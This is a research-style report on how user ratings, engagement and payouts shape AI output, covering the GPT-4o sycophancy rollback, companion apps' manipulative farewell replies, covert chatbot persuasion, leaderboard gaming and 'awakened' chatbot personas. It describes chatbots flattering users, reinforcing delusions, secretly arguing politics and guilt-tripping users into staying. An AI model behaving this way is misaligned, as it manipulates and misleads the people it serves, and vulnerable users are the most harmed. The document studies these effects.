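AI's advantage over human persuaders also seems to come from how much it can say. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and human messages, although results varied widely between studies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested live conversations and found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The limit cut the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

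Participants in these conversations were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If people cannot tell which claims are false, their reactions do little to reward accuracy.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Short-lived persuasion could still drive a feedback loop, because people click, rate or donate before the effect fades. In one of the experiments, people who had just talked to an AI about Save the Children gave the charity an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

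A system would learn different things depending on which reaction it was trained to increase. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the models to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the rate by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

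Across the versions tested, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. This evidence is limited because the strategies differed much less in how many signatures they won than in how far they moved opinions, which left little variation to predict. The result for information more directly suggests that a campaign that trained a model on signatures might end up with less information in its messages than one that trained on changes of opinion. Conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

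All these studies paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for a month, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, those users' views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument in a survey. The effect on support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point with the chatbot and 21 in the survey.

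Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. But users who did see the arguments were not much more persuaded, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert mention contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open argument, so it may be too short to change someone's mind.

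Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not send fewer messages during the study. Velez and colleagues then used an open reward model to score covert and openly argumentative replies to the same 437 messages, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A chatbot trained on ratings or retention would therefore probably learn to avoid open political argument, unless its operator gave it another incentive to persuade.

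### What engagement ranking adds

A social platform's ranking program determines which posts users see and can be persuaded by. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of Twitter's ranking program in February 2023, before the platform was renamed X. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together, and the users answered questions about each tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

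Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Because each person rated both sets of tweets, differences between users cannot explain these results. The comparison mostly separates the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow, although ranking also influences that choice over time.

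Overall, the same users said they wanted tweets like those in the engagement feed slightly more than tweets like those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they valued the political tweets in the engagement feed less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted from political posts.

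Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same in both feeds. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without showing people more posts from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might get quite different results.

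*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

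| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Share of posts liked (control → changed feed) | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Share of posts reposted (control → changed feed) | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |

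The changes in warmth were small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that they match about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The margins of error were wide, and the true effect of showing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey. The design isolates the effect of hostile content better than comparing an engagement feed with a chronological one, because those feeds differ in many ways.

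None of the changes in likes or reposts was statistically significant, and the researchers take this as a sign that a platform could reduce hostility at little cost to its business. But all four figures moved in the direction expected if hostile posts drew more engagement. The table shows likes rising by a fifth in the feed with more hostility, and if that rise is real, it would be a strong signal to a program that ranks posts by likes. However, hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Both got more than posts about other subjects, so ranking by engagement may promote hostility mainly by promoting politics.

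Changing the whole feed has had less effect on hostility between parties. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which X users spent seven weeks on either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one. Moving to the ranked feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but it did not change how people felt about their opponents. Milli and colleagues note that earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no significant effect on those feelings. These results do not necessarily conflict with the effect of reducing hostile posts by 91%, which is a much more targeted change than switching feeds.

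In the seven-week experiment, people on the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. This helps explain why switching back did not reverse the change in opinions. Ranking can therefore bring an account followers that it keeps when the ranking changes.

### AI-written posts, with and without labels

These ranking studies did not separate AI-written posts from human ones, so they cannot show whether people engage differently with the two. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts, scoring each from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments.

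Nearly all of this difference came from what the posts contained. AI-assisted posts were longer, which accounted for about 60% of the difference, and had fewer links, which accounted for another 34%. They were also more likely to ask readers to comment, share or follow. Such requests were too rare to explain much of the difference, but posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them. Once the researchers controlled for these and other features, posts with higher AI scores no longer got more total engagement, though they still got slightly more comments. An author could have got most of the same benefit by writing longer posts without AI.

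The study was observational, and people who care more about attention may both use AI and work harder on their posts. It also cannot separate readers' tastes from LinkedIn's ranking, which may favour some lengths or formats. The detector is imperfect and classed 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

Random assignment avoids the first of these problems. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested several AI tools on a social platform. The 680 participants engaged and produced more with the tools but found the content less authentic and lower in quality, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). One tool, a chatbot that answered questions about posts, had instructions to encourage people to like and comment, so some of the extra engagement may reflect this prompting rather than a preference for AI-written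 posts.

Telling people that AI made a post often reduces engagement. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School compared reactions to identical content with and without AI labels. Engagement fell substantially when content was labelled as fully AI-generated, and less when it was labelled as AI-enhanced. *Made with AI* combined data from TikTok with six experiments and also found a drop. Viewers inferred from the label that the creator had put in less effort, which weakened their sense of personal connection. Labels that signalled more effort could reduce the drop.

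Other studies have found little or no effect. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes two from 2025, one of which asked people how likely they were to engage with a post instead of observing what they did. Differences in label wording and content type could also explain some of the disagreement.

An AI label that reduces a post's likes may not make its message less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans changed their minds about as much whether or not they knew that AI had written the message.

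Labels can also change how people see the posts around them. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this with images. According to the summary in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, labelled images seemed less authentic, while unlabelled images nearby seemed more authentic. An operator who leaves the label off may therefore avoid the loss of engagement and also benefit from other people's labels. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) warns that lower engagement could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI, which matters for any platform rule that relies on creators to label their own posts.

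### Reactions that have yet to reach the writer

The persuasion trials show that AI-written text can change what people think and do, and that selecting replies by their effect on people can strengthen that effect. They do not show that any chatbot in public use has learned to persuade this way. The ranking trials show that ranking posts by engagement changes what people see and that hostile posts affect how they feel, but the trials were too short and too small to change what other people wrote. Milli and colleagues point out that if writers learn to produce the kind of posts the ranking favors, those posts will also fill the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds will understate the ranking's total effect.

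The LinkedIn study comes closest to observing how writers respond. Authors whose AI scores rose between the first and second halves of the period got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, while authors whose scores fell lost 6.4% of their engagement. But Wu and colleagues measured AI use and engagement over the same two halves, so they cannot tell whether authors used more AI because earlier AI-assisted posts had done well. A platform could test this by randomly giving some AI-assisted posts extra exposure and checking whether their authors used more AI in their next posts.

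## Chatbots shaped by user ratings and retention

A company that runs a chatbot controls what the chatbot writes and records what users do, so it can easily test how users' reactions affect the output. It also has a financial reason to act on the results, because its income from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising depends on people coming back. The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

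### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released within days, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it gave more detail and was less certain about the cause.

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, which score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

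Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.7. If ratings make up 15% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.57 to 0.53. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.54. The two answers tie at 25%, so two changes that each add 15 percentage points to the weight of ratings could each look harmless when tested alone, yet cause flattery when combined.

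Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert staff talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

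Users' ratings of earlier answers helped train the updated model, and their reactions in the A/B test then helped persuade OpenAI to release it. But neither explanation compares the model with a version trained without the ratings, as Meta's researchers did with heart reactions, so the ratings could have caused most of the extra flattery or only a little of it.

### How much daily use mattered

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company paid close attention to whether people returned to ChatGPT. OpenAI's own explanation refers to this only as "usage patterns". The article's sources include both named and anonymous people.

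| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A/B tests recorded thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Published by OpenAI |
| Good A/B results outweighed the testers' doubts | Published by OpenAI |
| OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which was controversial among staff | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, in an interview |
| People who tried the April version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily | Four unnamed employees |
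| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off | An unnamed team member, consistent with OpenAI's account |
| In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that aimed for 5% more daily users by the end of the year | Four unnamed employees with access to internal messages |

OpenAI's own account shows that users' reactions decided the release. Only anonymous sources said that daily returns were among those reactions, although their claim fits the published description of the tests. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper said that the model was trained directly on retention. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at whether users return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

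The rollback did not remove the sycophancy entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how much training on ratings contributed. A simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests that sycophancy can be dangerous even for careful people, since a chatbot that tends to agree could make a perfectly rational user confident in a false belief. An A/B test that reports averages could easily miss severe harm to a few users, such as the gameable ones whom Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to target.

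GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default model in August 2025, validated users less than GPT-4o did. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of test conversations, evaluators reported that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and reinforced delusions, while GPT-5 mostly challenged delusions. GPT-5 still sometimes softened a correction by first appearing to agree with a conspiracy theory.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Turley reportedly said in the October message that the safer version was not connecting with people. Altman announced that users would be able to choose a friendlier personality. Users had complained about flattery in April, but some missed it in August, so listening to users can push a company toward flattery or away from it.

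### What users notice that tests miss

The same episode is also the strongest argument for collecting user feedback, because OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy and public complaints made it obvious within days. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

Users also bring problems that a company has not thought to test. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Paid raters who judge sample answers to prepared prompts would probably miss this kind of change. They also rarely find out whether the advice worked, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-down may have just tried the recipe or run the code.

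OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up may be less informative. An experiment by Chai Research, which runs a companion app, supports this. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' star ratings and used them to choose the chatbot's replies. Choosing replies likely to earn at least two stars out of four made conversations 8.7% longer, and raising the threshold to three made them 9.8% longer. A threshold of four had no clear effect (1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points). About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so a top rating did little to distinguish a great reply from an ordinary one.

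This suggests using negative ratings mainly to find failures for staff to investigate. A company can do that without training its chatbot to maximise approval.

### Training for longer conversations

Chai's main experiments used signals from users' behavior rather than ratings. The researchers counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, or if the user did not press the button for a different reply. They trained a small reward model on these signals and used it to pick the best of four replies. They then followed separate groups of new users for 30 days.

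| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All figures are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. The reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy for the retention Chai wanted, perhaps because a reply that is confusing or leaves a question open can prolong a conversation. The paper's abstract links conversations up to 70% longer with a retention gain of more than 30%, but in this test the version with that gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

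The experiments went through the feedback loop only once. Irvine and colleagues planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, which they called a "data fly-wheel". They measured engagement but not whether the extra conversation was good for people. The chatbot, GPT-J, is tiny by current standards, but their method works with any model that can write several replies to choose from.

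### Replies to people who say goodbye

A companion app can also prolong a conversation by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The study checked 200 replies from each app for tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something left to say, or refusing to let the user go.

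Such tactics appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average excluding Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the rate was 31%.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with one of six replies, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

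| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint of something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

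Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain the increases. In a sample of conversations in which people kept writing, about three-quarters of the people said again that they wanted to leave. Chai's signal was whether the user sent two more messages, so a reward model trained on it would score many of these conversations as successes.

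Such tactics can also drive customers away. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Participants also thought the company was more likely to face legal action, a risk that laws on companion chatbots could increase. A test lasting a few hours would capture the extra messages but miss most of these drawbacks. The tactics also have limited reach, because people said goodbye in only 12 to 23% of conversations in three earlier datasets.

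The audit does not show that training for retention produced the manipulative replies. A chatbot playing a clingy character might plead with users because clingy characters in fiction often do. Chai, which had published experiments on training for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps. Flourish differed from the others in both purpose and business model, and a single app is weak evidence about the effect of either. A company could settle the question by training the same companion with and without a retention reward and comparing how the two versions say goodbye.

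### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI gained another financial reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT when it launched advertising in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising helps pay for free access to a service with more than a billion weekly users.

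In early December, OpenAI's finance chief said that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). This rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so a shopping holiday can inflate it.

ChatGPT uses a language model to interpret the conversation and help find suitable ads, which then compete in an auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). This process runs separately from the system that writes answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

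The separation should make it harder for an advertiser's payment to directly change the wording of an answer. But OpenAI can still earn more by releasing whichever version of ChatGPT people use most, because more conversations give it more chances to show ads. Whether it releases that version depends on which measures it uses to decide A/B tests, and on whether the promised checks on behaviour can override those measures.

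### Leaderboards decided by votes

Developers can also adapt chatbots to people who are not their customers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into scores that take account of how strong each opponent was. On its scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes between them, leaving out ties:

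1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chatbot with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to seek even small gains.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score applies best-of-n selection to whole models. Some of its advantage comes from luck and some from real differences in how much voters like each version.

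To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between scores benefits from the error. With margins of this size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

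LMArena estimates the advantage at 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes come in. It also objects that the gains of 50 to 100 points in the researchers' simulation depend on how much variation they assumed. Both sides have an interest in the result, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

A version that voters really prefer keeps its advantage as new votes come in. LMArena says testing is useful because it helps developers find such versions. That would be a benefit if voters reliably preferred better answers, but Llama 4 gives some reason to doubt that they do. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, and voters had seen longer, emoji-filled answers that the public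 version did not produce. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Developers can also train on the prompts and votes that LMArena collects. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. But LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with a language model as the judge. The model therefore adapted to a simulated audience, and the gain with real voters could be smaller.

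The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, address some of these problems. Scores from private testing stay preliminary until enough new people have voted, and a model with an early public score must match the one its developer releases. Developers may still test several private versions and receive conversation data from those tests, so they can keep tuning their models to voters' taste as long as they release the model they tuned.

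### Communities that share chatbot personas

Users sometimes pass text from one chatbot to others. In some online communities, people post messages from a persona (a character with a name and personality that a chatbot has adopted), and others paste these messages into their own chats. The pasted text can change what those chatbots write without any action by the companies that run them.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the best-known description of people who believe they have "awakened" their chatbot. Lopez looked by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found many such users. Their chatbots' personas tended to write about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, themes that Lopez links to the "spiritual bliss" seen in conversations between copies of Claude. Users shared "seeds", prompts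 meant to bring out a similar persona in any chatbot, and "spores", files that preserve a particular persona.

Lopez calls many of these personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs and get users to spread them, though she thinks this is probably not deliberate. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, soon after OpenAI's March update and before the April update that it withdrew. The great majority of cases began with GPT-4o. In several, users complained that others had stolen their chatbot's insights, which suggests that the same model had independently produced similar ideas for different people.

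But Lopez searched for people who had posted publicly about this kind of experience, saw few full transcripts and had no comparison group. Her finding about GPT-4o is also less striking because the model handled about 65% of ChatGPT queries, according to a figure she cites. That share cannot explain the timing, since GPT-4o had already been available for almost a year. Copying could explain it, since the early growth of copying is easy to miss.

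A commenter on the post suggested instead that users spread the text because they believe it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and in danger has an ordinary, altruistic reason to post on its behalf. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivate many users, but replied that the chatbots also inflate users' sense of importance, and that a parasite can benefit from a willing host. Gizmodo suggested that the chatbots were probably copying cultish language from their training data.

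The two explanations are compatible, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a case with elements of both. A user asked for a message that would preserve a chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The user pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user copied and selected the text, but the chatbot wrote it and encouraged the user to continue.

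Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a similar persona about half the time, but she does not report how often such personas appeared without a seed. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict. One testable prediction is that users would keep and repost the seeds that work best, so later seeds would produce personas more reliably than earlier ones. Researchers could check this by running seeds with known dates on the same model, alongside ordinary prompts of similar length.

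These communities also influenced OpenAI's decisions. When the company retired GPT-4o in August 2025, many users mourned it like a friend, and OpenAI brought it back within days after a public campaign. Some members also try to influence future models by posting long AI-written manifestos that they hope developers will collect as training text. Lopez recommends that developers filter this material out.

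## AI content made for platform payouts

A lot of AI content exists because platforms pay for attention, unlike the chatbot personas that communities share mainly out of belief and curiosity. YouTube shares advertising and subscription income with the channels in its Partner Program, and Facebook has paid bonuses for popular posts. Platforms paid for views before generative AI, which mainly lowered the cost of making something to post. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes a YouTuber who showed her million-plus followers how to make a children's video in minutes. She asked ChatGPT for simple, repetitive lyrics and put them into a video generator, which produced an animation of dancing children and animals.

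### Why cheap production favours volume

In a hypothetical case, an AI video costs $0.50 to make and upload, and the platform pays $0.10 per thousand views, so a video breaks even at 5,000 views. An operator who uploads 1,000 videos spends $500. If ten of them get a million views each and the other 990 get almost none, the platform still pays the operator $1,000, twice what the videos cost.

The table compares this operator with two people who spend the same $500 on videos made without AI. A hit is a video that gets a million views, which pays $100.

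| | Careful video | Hasty video made by hand | AI video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one video | $20 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Videos for $500 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a hit | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of hits | 7.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Average income | $750 | $100 | $1,000 |

Without AI, careful work makes a profit of $250 and hasty work loses $400. With AI, hasty work is the most profitable of the three, although a careful video is still 30 times as likely to be a hit. For a given budget, the cheap videos earn more whenever the ratio of costs per video (here 40) exceeds the ratio of hit rates (here 30). If careful producers also used AI and it halved their costs, they would make 50 videos and earn $1,500, so the result depends on how much AI saves each kind of producer.

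Volume also makes income more predictable. Someone who uploads 20 of these AI videos has an 82% chance of getting no hit, but for someone who uploads 1,000 the chance is less than one in 20,000. A beginner will therefore usually earn nothing from a method that gives a large operator a reliable income.

Profits attract more operators, but people have limited time to watch. As uploads grow faster than viewing, the average video gets fewer views, and making videos stops being profitable once the average falls to 5,000. If the cost of a video then drops to $0.05, operators can keep adding videos until the average is 500. Cheaper production should therefore lead to huge numbers of videos with very few views each, even if operators as a group lose no money.

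### How operators learn from view counts

An operator can get more hits by copying whatever did well than by uploading at random. Suppose that one theme in ten is strong and gives each video a 5.5% chance of being a hit, while other themes give 0.5%. An operator who tries 1,000 themes with one video each gets ten hits on average. About five or six of these come from strong themes, and the other four or five come from weaker themes by chance.

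The operator can't tell which of the ten themes are strong and which were just lucky, so the next 1,000 videos copy all ten, with 100 on each. This batch produces about 32 hits and earns about $3,250. It also shows which themes were lucky, because a strong theme gets five or six hits out of 100 and a weak one usually gets none or one. A third batch that uses only the strong themes produces about 55 hits and earns about $5,500, as long as viewers haven't yet tired of them.

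The video generator's weights don't change between batches. The feedback loop runs through the operator, who reads the view counts and changes the prompts. If the platform hid the view counts and paid a flat fee, the third batch would look like the first.

View counts are usually public, so other operators can copy successful videos without paying to make the first batch. *The creator economy's stance on AI is shifting* (Mercante, 2026) reports that YouTube has announced a tool for A/B testing videos. These tests should help operators distinguish a video's appeal from luck faster than ordinary view counts do.

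### Facebook in 2023 and 2024

*Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. It found that these people learned from one another's likes. They also learned how to make the images from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram, a messaging app.

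In one Hindi tutorial, the instructor scrolled through a Facebook Page with 112,000 followers that posted almost nothing but AI images of starving children, disasters and emaciated people, including an old man being eaten by insects. He said Indian audiences are emotional and share such pictures, and told viewers to start a similar Page and collect Facebook's "performance bonus". He also recommended copying a Page of houses shaped like animals, because its visitors came mainly from the US, where advertisers pay more per view. Likes on one person's pictures therefore influenced what other people made, and advertisers' rates gave operators in India a reason to make pictures for Americans.

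The instructor's claims about income are less reliable. He said Facebook paid $100 per 1,000 likes and that a picture with 700 likes must have earned $100, but at that rate it would have earned $70. He also had a reason to exaggerate, because he attracted viewers with the promise of easy money.

*How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 125 Pages that each posted at least 50 AI images. The median Page had 81,000 followers. A picture of a kitchen, from a Page previously about cooking, got 40 million views and was among the ten most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Another picture, which showed Jesus as a crab being worshipped by other crabs, was captioned "Made it with my own hands!" and drew 209,000 reactions.

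Not all of these Pages depended on Facebook's bonuses. Spam Pages typically used the first comment to link to websites full of advertisements, and some of these websites seemed to consist mostly of AI-written text. Scam Pages offered products that did not exist or tried to get personal details from commenters.

Several patterns suggest that the Page owners were learning from reactions. Pages posted images in batches, such as a few dozen snow carvings and then a few dozen watermelon carvings. Apparently unconnected Pages used the same captions, and posts with one phrase about a first cake collected more than a million interactions in about three months. Several older Pages that had mostly posted links switched to striking AI images, possibly because their owners thought Facebook ranked pictures more highly.

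Other explanations also fit. Pages may have switched to images because image generators had made them cheap to produce. DiResta and Goldstein found many of the Pages by searching for repeated captions, so their sample was bound to contain a lot of repetition. They did not interview any owners and say they cannot be sure of the owners' aims.

Facebook's ranking made it easier for new Pages to find an audience. Posts from sources that users had no connection to rose from 8% of main-feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. A picture could therefore reach millions of people who had never followed the Page, and a new operator could test an idea without first building a following.

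### YouTube's most popular AI channels

The most widely quoted figures on AI content on YouTube come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. It surveyed 15,000 leading channels, the top 100 in every country, and found 278 that contained only AI slop. According to *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025), these channels together had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and earned about $117 million a year.

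Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* estimates the income of AI channels using data from October 2025. Researchers picked out the AI channels by hand from lists of trending channels. For each one, they used the midpoint of the income range given by Social Blade, a website that multiplies views by a typical rate of pay. They did not see any payment records, and the report says only that channels may be making millions "if they're monetizing their views".

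The total therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate. The most-viewed channel, an Indian one about a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views. At the $0.10 rate in the invented example, all 63 billion views would have earned $6.3 million. Some channels also have income that the estimate leaves out. A South Korean channel that shows pets defeating wild animals, with 2.02 billion views, had what looked like an affiliate link to an online shop. Such links usually pay a commission on sales.

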